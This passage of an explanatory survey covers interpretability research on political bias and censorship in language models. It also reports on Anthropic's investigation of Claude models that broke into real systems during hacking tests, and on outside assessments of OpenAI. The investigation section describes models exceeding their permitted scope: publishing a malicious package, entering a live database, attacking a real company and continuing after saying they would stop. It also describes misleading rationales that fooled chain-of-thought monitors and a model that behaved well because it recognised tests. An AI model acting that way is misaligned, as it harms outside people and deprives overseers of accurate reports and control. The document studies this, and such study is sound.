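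Tam also steered both versions along individual features. A feature for anti-Biden rhetoric made the earlier version call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the aligned version still described them neutrally. Tam infers that alignment training stopped partisan features from affecting the text. But training may have only weakened their effect, because steering along the whole partisan direction did change the aligned model's text in the other paper. At the highest strength, the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score by about 1.5, compared with 12 for the whole direction.

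The aligned model's behaviour also seems to depend on the format. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, it continued the phrases as if writing a news article or opinion piece, while in *The Neutral Mask* it mostly replied as an assistant. Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise invented a sport for Michael Batkin only outside the chat format. A test on bare phrases may therefore be a poor guide to the answers users get.

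Refusals may also cause confusion. In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B to respond to 126 political statements as a liberal or a conservative. Gemma handled both roles, but Llama often refused to answer as a conservative, especially on socially contentious topics. The models differed in the same way when activation steering was used to push them towards conservative answers.

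Kabir and colleagues suggest that Llama may refuse because it lacks the features it needs to answer, rather than because of a liberal leaning or a safety rule. On average, each statement activated 7.3 times as many autoencoder features in Gemma as in Llama, and removing a small set of Gemma's political features made it refuse more often. The counts are weak evidence because they come from two separately trained autoencoders, and the one for Llama was trained on the version without instruction training. The removal experiment is stronger evidence, although damaging a model in other ways might also make it refuse.

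### Searching for the parts that cause a bias

If a bias came from a few connections inside the model, developers might be able to remove it without retraining. In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) looked for such connections in two sizes of GPT-2 and in Llama-2. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "Afghan people are so" and compared the probabilities of positive and negative next words. They then used attribution patching to rank the connections by their effect on this comparison.

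Putting "As expected," at the start of the sentence changed most of the top connections for nationality, even though it barely changed the meaning. The connections for gender bias were more consistent across wordings. Further training on Shakespeare also changed the top connections, although the text had nothing to do with nationality.

The researchers then replaced the values on the top connections with values from a corrupted prompt. In GPT-2 Large, this raised the nationality bias by 9% for the plain sentence but lowered it by 71% for the version with "As expected". In GPT-2 Small, it lowered the bias by 36% for the plain sentence but also lowered the model's performance on a grammar test by 23%.

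Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, found similar problems with "us versus them" bias, the tendency to continue text about "we" more positively than text about "they". They tested Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and two sizes of GPT-2 with 660 prompts covering 165 kinds of identity, including political ones. The bias persisted when the models wrote 30 tokens instead of one.

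They conclude that the bias is concentrated in a small number of connections, but their figures only partly support this. When they kept only the top 30 connections, the bias score differed from the full model's by 0.142 to 0.220, which is large given that the full models scored only 0.175 to 0.293. If the reduced models scored lower than the full ones, as they probably did, the 30 connections reproduced only 14–39% of the bias.

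Estimated importance also predicted the actual effect poorly. In Llama-2, removing the top 1% of connections lowered the attribution score for positive text about "we" by roughly 70%. But patching the top 1% reduced the measured bias by 26%, compared with 6% for random connections. Some of that reduction may come from damage to the model's general language ability, which patching the top connections also badly impaired.

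The connections were unstable here too. After training on Shakespeare, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its top connections for positive text about "we", while Llama-2 kept only 2%. So an explanation of bias in one version of a model may not apply to the next version.

A model's stated opinion can depend on sentence structure. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) rewrote 239 policy statements from websites that help voters choose a party. They used six types of rewrite, four of which kept the meaning. For example, "Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate" became "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be able to request". Four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters rated their agreement from 1 to 7.

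In the two Gemma models, rewrites that kept the meaning typically moved the rating by about half a point to just over one point. Ratings differed more between policy statements, typically by 1.6 to 2.3 points. The models also had trouble with negation. When they gave a clear opinion on both versions, the two opinions were inconsistent in up to 27% of cases for some rewrites.

Huang and colleagues then patched activations from the original statement into a run on the rewritten one. Copying the whole output of a middle or late layer at the prompt's last token restored the original rating best. This partly follows from the method, because the last layer's output at that token completely determines the next token, so copying it has to restore the answer. The researchers acknowledge that the places where the rating can be restored may not be where the sensitivity to wording begins.

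### Censorship in Chinese models

Political censorship is an easier case because the baseline is clearer. Most people would agree that an answer about a historical event shouldn't deny or invent basic facts. The cause is also partly known, since Chinese law requires companies to filter content. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes hard censorship, where a model refuses to answer, from soft censorship, where it evades the question.

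Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied nine open models, eight of them Chinese. Probes separated 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 controls with 100% accuracy. This result was uninformative, because probes also separated food from technology perfectly and even succeeded with randomly shuffled labels. With thousands of activation values and only 48 examples, a probe can always find a dividing line.

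Frank therefore trained probes on five sensitive subjects and tested them on a sixth. Accuracy was 94–100%, compared with about 50% for shuffled labels in a similar test. But Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99%, higher than some of the Chinese models. A model can recognise that a subject is sensitive in China without censoring it.

To test what this representation does, Frank calculated the average difference in activations between the sensitive and control prompts, giving a direction $v$ of length 1. Frank then changed the activation $h$ in four models:

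$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

Three of the four models then gave accurate answers, while the fourth invented wrong events in 72% of cases. Frank also tested sentiment, formality and random directions as controls, and reports that the effect was specific to the political direction.

Frank calls this ablation, but the strength matters. The amount of $v$ left in the activation is

$$h' \cdot v = (1-\alpha)(h \cdot v)$$

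Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the direction, while $\alpha = 8$ reverses it and makes it seven times as strong. In Qwen3-8B, most refusals persisted at $\alpha = 2$ and disappeared at $\alpha = 8$. The intervention at $\alpha = 8$ is closer to strong steering than to removal, so it is weaker evidence about the original refusals.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training the base version of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, to match the activations of the instruction-trained version on harmless text. The two versions still differed sharply on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The same procedure left no such gap in Llama-2, an American model. This suggests that Qwen's later training specifically changed how it processes these subjects, but it doesn't show how the change affected any answer.

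Comparing individual directions across models is harder because each model has its own. In Frank's tests, a political direction from one model had no useful effect in another. The directions for political sensitivity and ordinary safety refusals were almost perpendicular in the models from three companies, but nearly the same in the early layers of a fourth company's model.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), a question about symbols used to remember June 4, 1989 activated two autoencoder features related to protests. The question doesn't mention a protest, so the model seems to have connected the date with the Tiananmen Square demonstrations. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned more sensitive keywords in its written reasoning than in its answers on nearly all of 99 heavily censored topics.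 Answers are usually shorter than the reasoning behind them, so this difference would be stronger evidence of suppression if it were larger than on ordinary topics.

### What would prove that one answer was biased

Suppose the user who mentions no party gets an answer with three arguments for background checks and one against. To prove that political bias produced this answer, a researcher would need to establish four premises:

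1. The answer is slanted by a baseline chosen in advance, such as an equal number of arguments for each side.
2. A component that represents a political position was active on this prompt, and a trace connects it to the slanted part of the answer.
3. Changing that component to a value it normally takes on similar prompts moves the answer towards the baseline, while equally large changes to other components don't.
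4. The component wasn't merely representing something innocent, such as the topic, the user, a quoted speaker or the format of the answer.

If all four hold, a political representation slanted the answer. This wouldn't show that the model has a political leaning, because its next answer might favour the other side.

The second premise is difficult because slant often consists of what an answer leaves out, and a missing argument has no token to trace. The researcher could instead find a point where the model might have presented either side, such as the start of the second argument, and explain the difference between the logits of "Supporters" and "Opponents". A graph with no political features wouldn't show that the model is unbiased, because the cause of a slant might lie in an error node or in the attention pattern.

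Most existing steering evidence relies on unusually large changes, so it does not meet the third premise. The swap of Texas for California is a better design because the new values came from a matching prompt. For gun control, the new values could come from a policy question on which the model gives balanced answers.

To test the fourth premise, the researcher could ask the reverse question, whether the country should abolish background checks. If the same component now adds arguments for abolishing them, it promotes whatever the question proposes rather than one political side. Neutral questions about guns could show whether the component just represents the subject, and changing the user's apparent party could show whether it represents the user.

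Representing the user is harmless in itself. If the user is a hunter, choosing examples that a hunter will recognise may be helpful, but leaving out the strongest opposing argument to please the hunter is a fault. The trace could look much the same in both cases, with a path from the user's description to the choice of words.

None of these studies establishes all four premises for a single answer. Frank comes closest, with a factual baseline, a measured direction, an intervention and several control directions. But the direction came from averages over many prompts rather than a trace of one answer, and the successful intervention on Qwen3-8B was far outside the normal range. Frank also does not fully rule out the innocent uses, because the direction is defined by the difference between sensitive and ordinary topics. However, the models then gave accurate answers on the same subjects, so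 the intervention can't simply have erased the topic.

### Why a trace can't supply the baseline

Unlike the others, the first premise depends on what the answer should have been. Suppose 80% of a country's people support a policy and an answer gives two arguments for each side. The answer is neutral if both sides should get equal space, but slanted against the policy if space should follow public opinion. If space should follow the strength of the evidence, whether the answer is slanted depends on how good the arguments are.

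A trace can explain why the model wrote two arguments for each side, but it would be the same under any standard of political neutrality, so it cannot show which standard is right. For example, if a component raises the probability of mentioning a scientific consensus, someone who wants equal space for each side might see its effect as bias, while someone who wants answers to follow the evidence might see it as accuracy.

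The training data determine the zero point of a partisan probe, so it can't be assumed to be a neutral baseline. In Tam's work, it separates the tweets of two American parties, which might both fall on the same side of the political centre in another country. The aligned model's score of 0.169 also shows that a balanced answer doesn't have to score zero.

In discussing fairness, Kim and colleagues also point out that some researchers want models to represent a broad range of views, while others care more about giving weight to groups with little power. These aims can require different answers to the same question, and choosing between them is a moral and political decision.

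The choice of baseline matters less for censorship than for gun control, because a false statement about what happened is a failure under almost any baseline. But the choice can still be disputed. Frank matched questions about sensitive Chinese events with questions about Western ones, such as Tiananmen Square with the shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. Someone could object that these two events differ greatly in scale and that a fair answer should treat them differently.

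### Comparing many answers

Many questions about bias can be answered from the model's outputs alone. A researcher can ask the gun-control question hundreds of times, varying the user's apparent party, the wording and the order of the options. With a stated baseline, the results show whether answers are slanted on average, whether they change with the user, and whether the slant persists when the user mentions no party. If the same pattern appears across many topics, this is direct evidence of a leaning in the model's behaviour, whatever the mechanism.

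*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) used this approach on Chinese models, changing only the political subject of each request. It also found that 23% of answers to political requests in Chinese avoided helping without openly refusing, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. A test that counted only refusals would have missed this difference. Frank found a similar change over three generations of one model family, in which refusals fell from 25% to zero while the answers increasingly followed the Chinese government's account.

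The way a question is asked can also make a model appear to lean politically. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 24 models in which most conversational models gave answers left of centre. Gurgurov and colleagues found that larger models moved towards left-wing, libertarian positions. Tam points out that such studies typically make the model agree or disagree with a statement, which rules out a balanced reply. In open-ended tests, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave balanced replies. Both results can be right, but they describe different situations, and open-ended questions are closer to how most people use a chatbot.

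Small samples are another risk. With eight prompts per condition, Frank seemed to find that many models treated Chinese subjects differently, but with 32 prompts the effect remained in only a few Chinese models. The scoring also needs checking, because AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did.

Comparing a model's answers to different users doesn't show how a difference arises. If a Republican user keeps getting a different answer about background checks than a Democratic user, the model might be responding to the party or to another detail in the message, such as a mention of hunting. Giving the Democratic user the same hobby in further prompts can separate the two. If the difference remains, tracing can show which representation of the user affects the answer and where a developer might intervene.

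## Use by AI laboratories and commercial interpretability firms

AI companies can examine the internal workings of their own models, which most outsiders can't do. The most detailed public account of a company doing this to explain its models' conduct is Anthropic's September 2026 investigation of four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

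### What the models did and what they wrote

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 planned to infect its target through PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It spent most of the session looking for an email address and phone number to register with, then published a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's live database.

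The model's chain of thought repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic largely accepted this explanation when it first reported the incident in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. By September it had changed its mind and wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Most of the evidence behind this change came from the model's behaviour. Researchers showed each response that Mythos 5 had received from a program or website to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the responses as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of actions.

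The researchers also edited the transcripts and reran the models from the edited point, much as one might remove a sentence from a prompt to see whether the answer changes. They did this for two other incidents. In one, an unreleased research model broke into unrelated organisations' systems after its target had shut down. In the other, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target.

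| Model | Change to the transcript | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Evidence that the internet is real | The model mentioned this possibility in 88% of runs instead of about 11%, but still acted outside the test in about 45% |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation is real | It backed off in 100% of runs instead of 5.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company is real | It accessed or attacked the company's system in 67% of runs instead of 69% |
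| Opus 4.7 | A notice that it has no permission | It did so in 23% of runs, and nearly always only read data |

These results suggest different causes. Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real but assumed it had permission, so more proof that the company was real made no difference. The research model's decision depended heavily on what its reasoning stated. Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation seems to have mattered much less. A clear message that it had reached a live public server did stop it from uploading the package as planned, but in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to upload it.

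Mythos 5 was also more likely to stop if it had recently been reminded which systems were in scope. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its decision, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent actions make it more likely to continue, and that this may also have biased how Mythos 5 interpreted new evidence.

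### Tools that describe activations in words

Anthropic also looked for information that the models represented but didn't write down. It mainly used two tools that don't trace circuits. This choice is understandable, because an attribution graph explains a single token and the transcripts contained up to 2,074 actions.

One tool was the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a paragraph of text $t$. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the paragraph and tries to recover the activation:

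$$h \;\longrightarrow\; t \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{h}$$

Reinforcement learning trains both models to bring $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to $h$. The paragraph serves the same purpose as the active features in a sparse autoencoder, but it can express more than a list of features. For example, it could state that a web page is real and that the model has just confirmed this.

The training doesn't reward the paragraph for being true. A false detail can survive if the reconstructor ignores it or if it helps reconstruction for an unrelated reason. Even so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, for three Claude models, the paragraphs became more informative during training. For instance, they mentioned a user's occupation when the conversation only implied it.

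The other tool, the template lens, compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word in a large body of text. It scores individual words, so it can detect a word like "perhaps" but not a whole claim.

An activation oracle is a related tool, a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether the model that produced it was treating the situation as a test. Unlike an NLA, it receives a question, so a researcher can ask about one particular thing, but the question may also suggest an answer.

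All these tools give a different kind of answer from a traced path. If a researcher applied an NLA to the end of the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, its output might mention Texas. This would suggest that the model represents Texas at that point, but it wouldn't show that "Dallas" activated "Texas" or that "Texas" contributed to "Austin". An attribution graph includes both links as hypotheses that the researcher can then test. The NLA's advantage is that anyone can read its output at any point in a long transcript without labelling features first.

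### What the activations added

Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA described something as real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt that the environment was simulated. At one point, the reasoning referred to a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real one.

The template lens produced a similarly suggestive result. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" had elevated scores at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

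The model may have represented the internet as real while writing the opposite. Alternatively, the NLA may have described the payment page rather than anything like a belief about it, since the page was real and an activation carries information about whatever the model has just read. The 19% would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for a model in an actual simulation.

The researchers also applied the NLA to the answers the model gave when they interrupted it with questions. In 103 of 2,430 answers (about 4%) that described its actions as harmless, the NLA repeatedly produced phrases about rationalising, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the NLA may simply have summarised these answers, since they really were arguments for continuing.

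For the research model, there was a comparison group. Asked whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real, the model answered no in 225 of 300 cases, then continued anyway in 210 of them. The NLA gave a stable sign of rationalising in 10 of those 210 answers, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This is less convincing than it sounds if the second group was small. With only the 15 remaining answers, for example, a true rate of 10 in 210 would produce no signs at all about half the time:

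$$\left(1 - \tfrac{10}{210}\right)^{15} \approx 0.48$$

Anthropic calls the internal evidence for Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own. It trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. The internal measurements are also limited to what the NLA and the template lens detected. Researchers would have to change the representation of "real" to find out whether it affected the model's actions.

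Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it with internet access deliberately switched on. A parallel investigation by AISI researchers suggests that simpler methods would have supported nearly all of the assessment's conclusions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation and questioned the model. They found that it made the same invalid arguments that its targets were simulated, and that it often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

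Laboratories still have a practical reason to want internal evidence. Anthropic found that its newer monitors for reviewing chains of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. A monitor that used activations might be harder to mislead. But Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this behaviour reliably, so an activation monitor would need to improve on those.

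Anthropic also searched its models' training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. The bias appeared in training transcripts but did not become more common as training continued. Circuit tracing might show how the model got from the evidence to a decision, but not which part of training made it biased.

### Other internal audits

Internal methods have made a clearer difference when models recognise that they are being tested. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misbehaviour on existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%. It had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction that represented awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had to identify that direction, but not the circuit that produced the awareness. The outputs alone would have been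 falsely reassuring, although more realistic tests might also have exposed the problem.

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs pointed to cases where the model represented that it was being tested but didn't write this in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the findings with independent methods, such as varying the prompt. They also gave NLAs to AI agents to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

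Individual neurons can also help with audits. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained open model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to find behaviours that the retraining had hidden. They also tested methods meant to make models forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, and most seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A test score alone wouldn't distinguish the two, since accuracy falls in both cases. Neurons were also useful for detecting harmful text, and generally did better than a keyword search.

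Anthropic's study of harmful intent and multiple-choice questions, described earlier, is the clearest example of what tracing can add. An ordinary test revealed the fall in accuracy, but explaining it required feature-level analysis.

### From reverse-engineering to monitoring

Both of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced its change on December 1, 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing a real safety problem and then a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for the problem. It advises trying simple methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and developing more complicated ones only if those fail.

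This advice came partly from the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. But nobody knew how much accuracy was enough, or how much a small improvement mattered in practice. Proxy tasks were more informative. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but this turned out to be mostly wrong. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given shortly after the announcement, Nanda described the new approach as a way to have more impact.

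One objection is that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that no one can predict their uses. Newton, for example, could hardly have planned the applications of mechanics before inventing it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues allow for curiosity-driven work but recommend setting a time limit and checking the result with a proxy task. Critics could reply that a time limit favours discoveries that become useful quickly.

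Another objection is that a proxy task can stop representing the real problem without anyone noticing. This risk is serious when a model recognises tests, as Sonnet 4.5's 0% result showed. Nanda, Engels and colleagues advise researchers to look for flaws in their own proxies, but a team under pressure to show progress has little incentive to find them.

Requiring interpretability tools to beat a probe or a prompt at detecting bad behaviour may also favour tools that detect well but contribute little to understanding. A circuit that explained an error perfectly could score worse than a classifier that explains nothing. But a developer who only needs to stop a harmful answer may reasonably prefer the classifier.

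Much of the disagreement is over whether many partial improvements can make AI systems safe enough, or whether safety requires a thorough understanding of how they work. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say that ambitious reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, though they don't claim it is useless. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are already readable, it may be closer than they think.

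Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of models' mechanisms, and now prioritises work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring models for misbehaviour that they don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team still does basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training.

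Lindsey gives several reasons for developers to use interpretability. They need to explain incidents like those of 2026, which often requires knowing what a model was representing when it acted. They also want to predict how training will change a model's behaviour. And chains of thought are becoming less reliable for monitoring, as seen in the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The incidents support Lindsey's argument that developers need better internal tools, but they also show that the existing ones still need much improvement. Attribution graphs are particularly poorly suited to monitoring, because a monitor may have to check every response as the model produces it.

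### Goodfire

Goodfire, the interpretability company whose studies of neurons and circuit tracing appear in earlier sections, sells products for language models and for the life sciences. Its boldest public claim, made in Cammarata's essay, is that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The companion study by Tigges and colleagues is more systematic but covers only one open model of moderate size. The published evidence therefore supports the idea that neurons are useful for analysis, but does not show that a customer could get a complete explanation of a leading model.

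OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its models had caused security breaches, CEO Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. Altman was especially interested in the work of Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher, The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more useful on its own, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

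Goodfire began working inside OpenAI under one of four agreements with outside organisations, which OpenAI announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire plans to publish some of them.

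Mowshowitz welcomes the extra interpretability work but thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. A contractor can do excellent work without being in a position to tell the public whether the client's models are safe.

Goodfire also has ties to two rival laboratories. Anthropic is an investor, and OpenAI is a partner that recently wanted to buy it. No public evidence suggests that these ties have affected Goodfire's results. But a company has an incentive to impress a possible buyer, and outsiders can't repeat an analysis of a model whose internals OpenAI keeps private. OpenAI's rules for the programme cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. How much these rules help will depend on how much of the evidence becomes public.

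### Transluce and the limits on access

Transluce, which developed the ADAG method for grouping neurons, is a non-profit. It offers a tool called Docent for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, and it publishes open tools for other researchers. It is also one of the four organisations at OpenAI, with different terms and a different task. Over six weeks from early December, its staff will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions:

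- Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.
- OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests it made and which OpenAI declined.
- Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

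Transluce's listed access includes raw chains of thought, test transcripts and safety documents, but not activations or weights. It can use some of its own tools, but the announcement doesn't mention circuit tracing. So the non-profit is more independent of OpenAI, but the company has a clearer way to access the model's internals.

Transluce avoids one conflict of interest by refusing payment, but it still depends on OpenAI for access and hopes to return for a broader assessment in 2027. That could make it reluctant to offend OpenAI. Publishing a list of declined requests is a good safeguard because it shows readers where OpenAI limited the investigation.

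Altman had promised outside researchers access like that of employees, but many safety researchers told NPR that the whole programme falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce agrees that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research, another of the four, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For the Claude incidents, Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, eight weeks of wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

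### Guide Labs and models built to be explained

Unlike companies that analyse existing models, Guide Labs designed a language model to expose the concepts and training data behind the model's outputs. The company's Clarity platform, from June 2026, uses this model.

A model that calculates each logit by adding contributions from labelled concepts could avoid some of the problems with transcoders, because those contributions are part of the model's own computation and there is no separate replacement model that might work differently. But the labels could still be wrong or too broad. A concept called "income", for example, might also carry information about where an applicant lives. If the model has an extra unlabelled component to improve its predictions, that component raises the same questions as an error node.

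A link to training data also needs testing, because a passage may resemble an answer without having caused it. For many customers, the most important limitation is that these explanations apply only to Guide Labs' own model, not to Claude or GPT-6. A customer therefore has to decide whether the explanations are worth any difference in quality between the models.

### What a customer can find out

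Most businesses use a closed model through an interface that accepts and returns text, so they can't run a probe, patch an activation or build an attribution graph. They may not see the full chain of thought either; Transluce had to negotiate for it.

They can still measure which parts of a prompt affect the answer. Suppose a bank uses a closed model to help assess loan applications, and it suspects that an applicant's postcode matters. It could run the same application many times with different postcodes. If the model recommends approval in 50 of 100 runs with one postcode and 30 of 100 with another, the difference is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation:

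$$\frac{0.5 - 0.3}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100} + \dfrac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}}} \approx 2.9$$

The bank would then know that the postcode affected the recommendation, but not whether the model used it to estimate property values, wealth or ethnicity. The bank could test some of these possibilities by adding the relevant information to the application. ContextCite would be harder to use because it needs probabilities, which an interface that returns only text doesn't provide.

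Regulated industries have particular reasons to want accurate explanations of individual decisions. In the United States, for instance, people who are refused credit are entitled to know the specific reasons. A model's own explanation may sound suitable and still be wrong, as when Haiku claimed to carry the 1 in an addition problem. Some banks are working on their own checks, and a team at Barclays has developed a monitoring method. But an alarm based on activations could prompt staff to review a decision without giving them a reason to pass on to the applicant.

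Some problems are hard to find from text alone. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged teams to discover it. The team that could use the model only through its ordinary interface failed. In a later analysis of the same model, searching its training data and examining its sparse autoencoder features worked best. Some methods that need only text also showed promise, such as having the model play a character with less reason to keep the goal secret.

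A customer without access to a model's internals could trace an open model that gives similar answers. The trace may suggest useful tests, but it would describe the open model, and similar answers can come from different mechanisms. A customer who needs internal evidence about its own system has to run an open model, buy one designed to provide that evidence, or rely on what the developer and its chosen assessors agree to publish.
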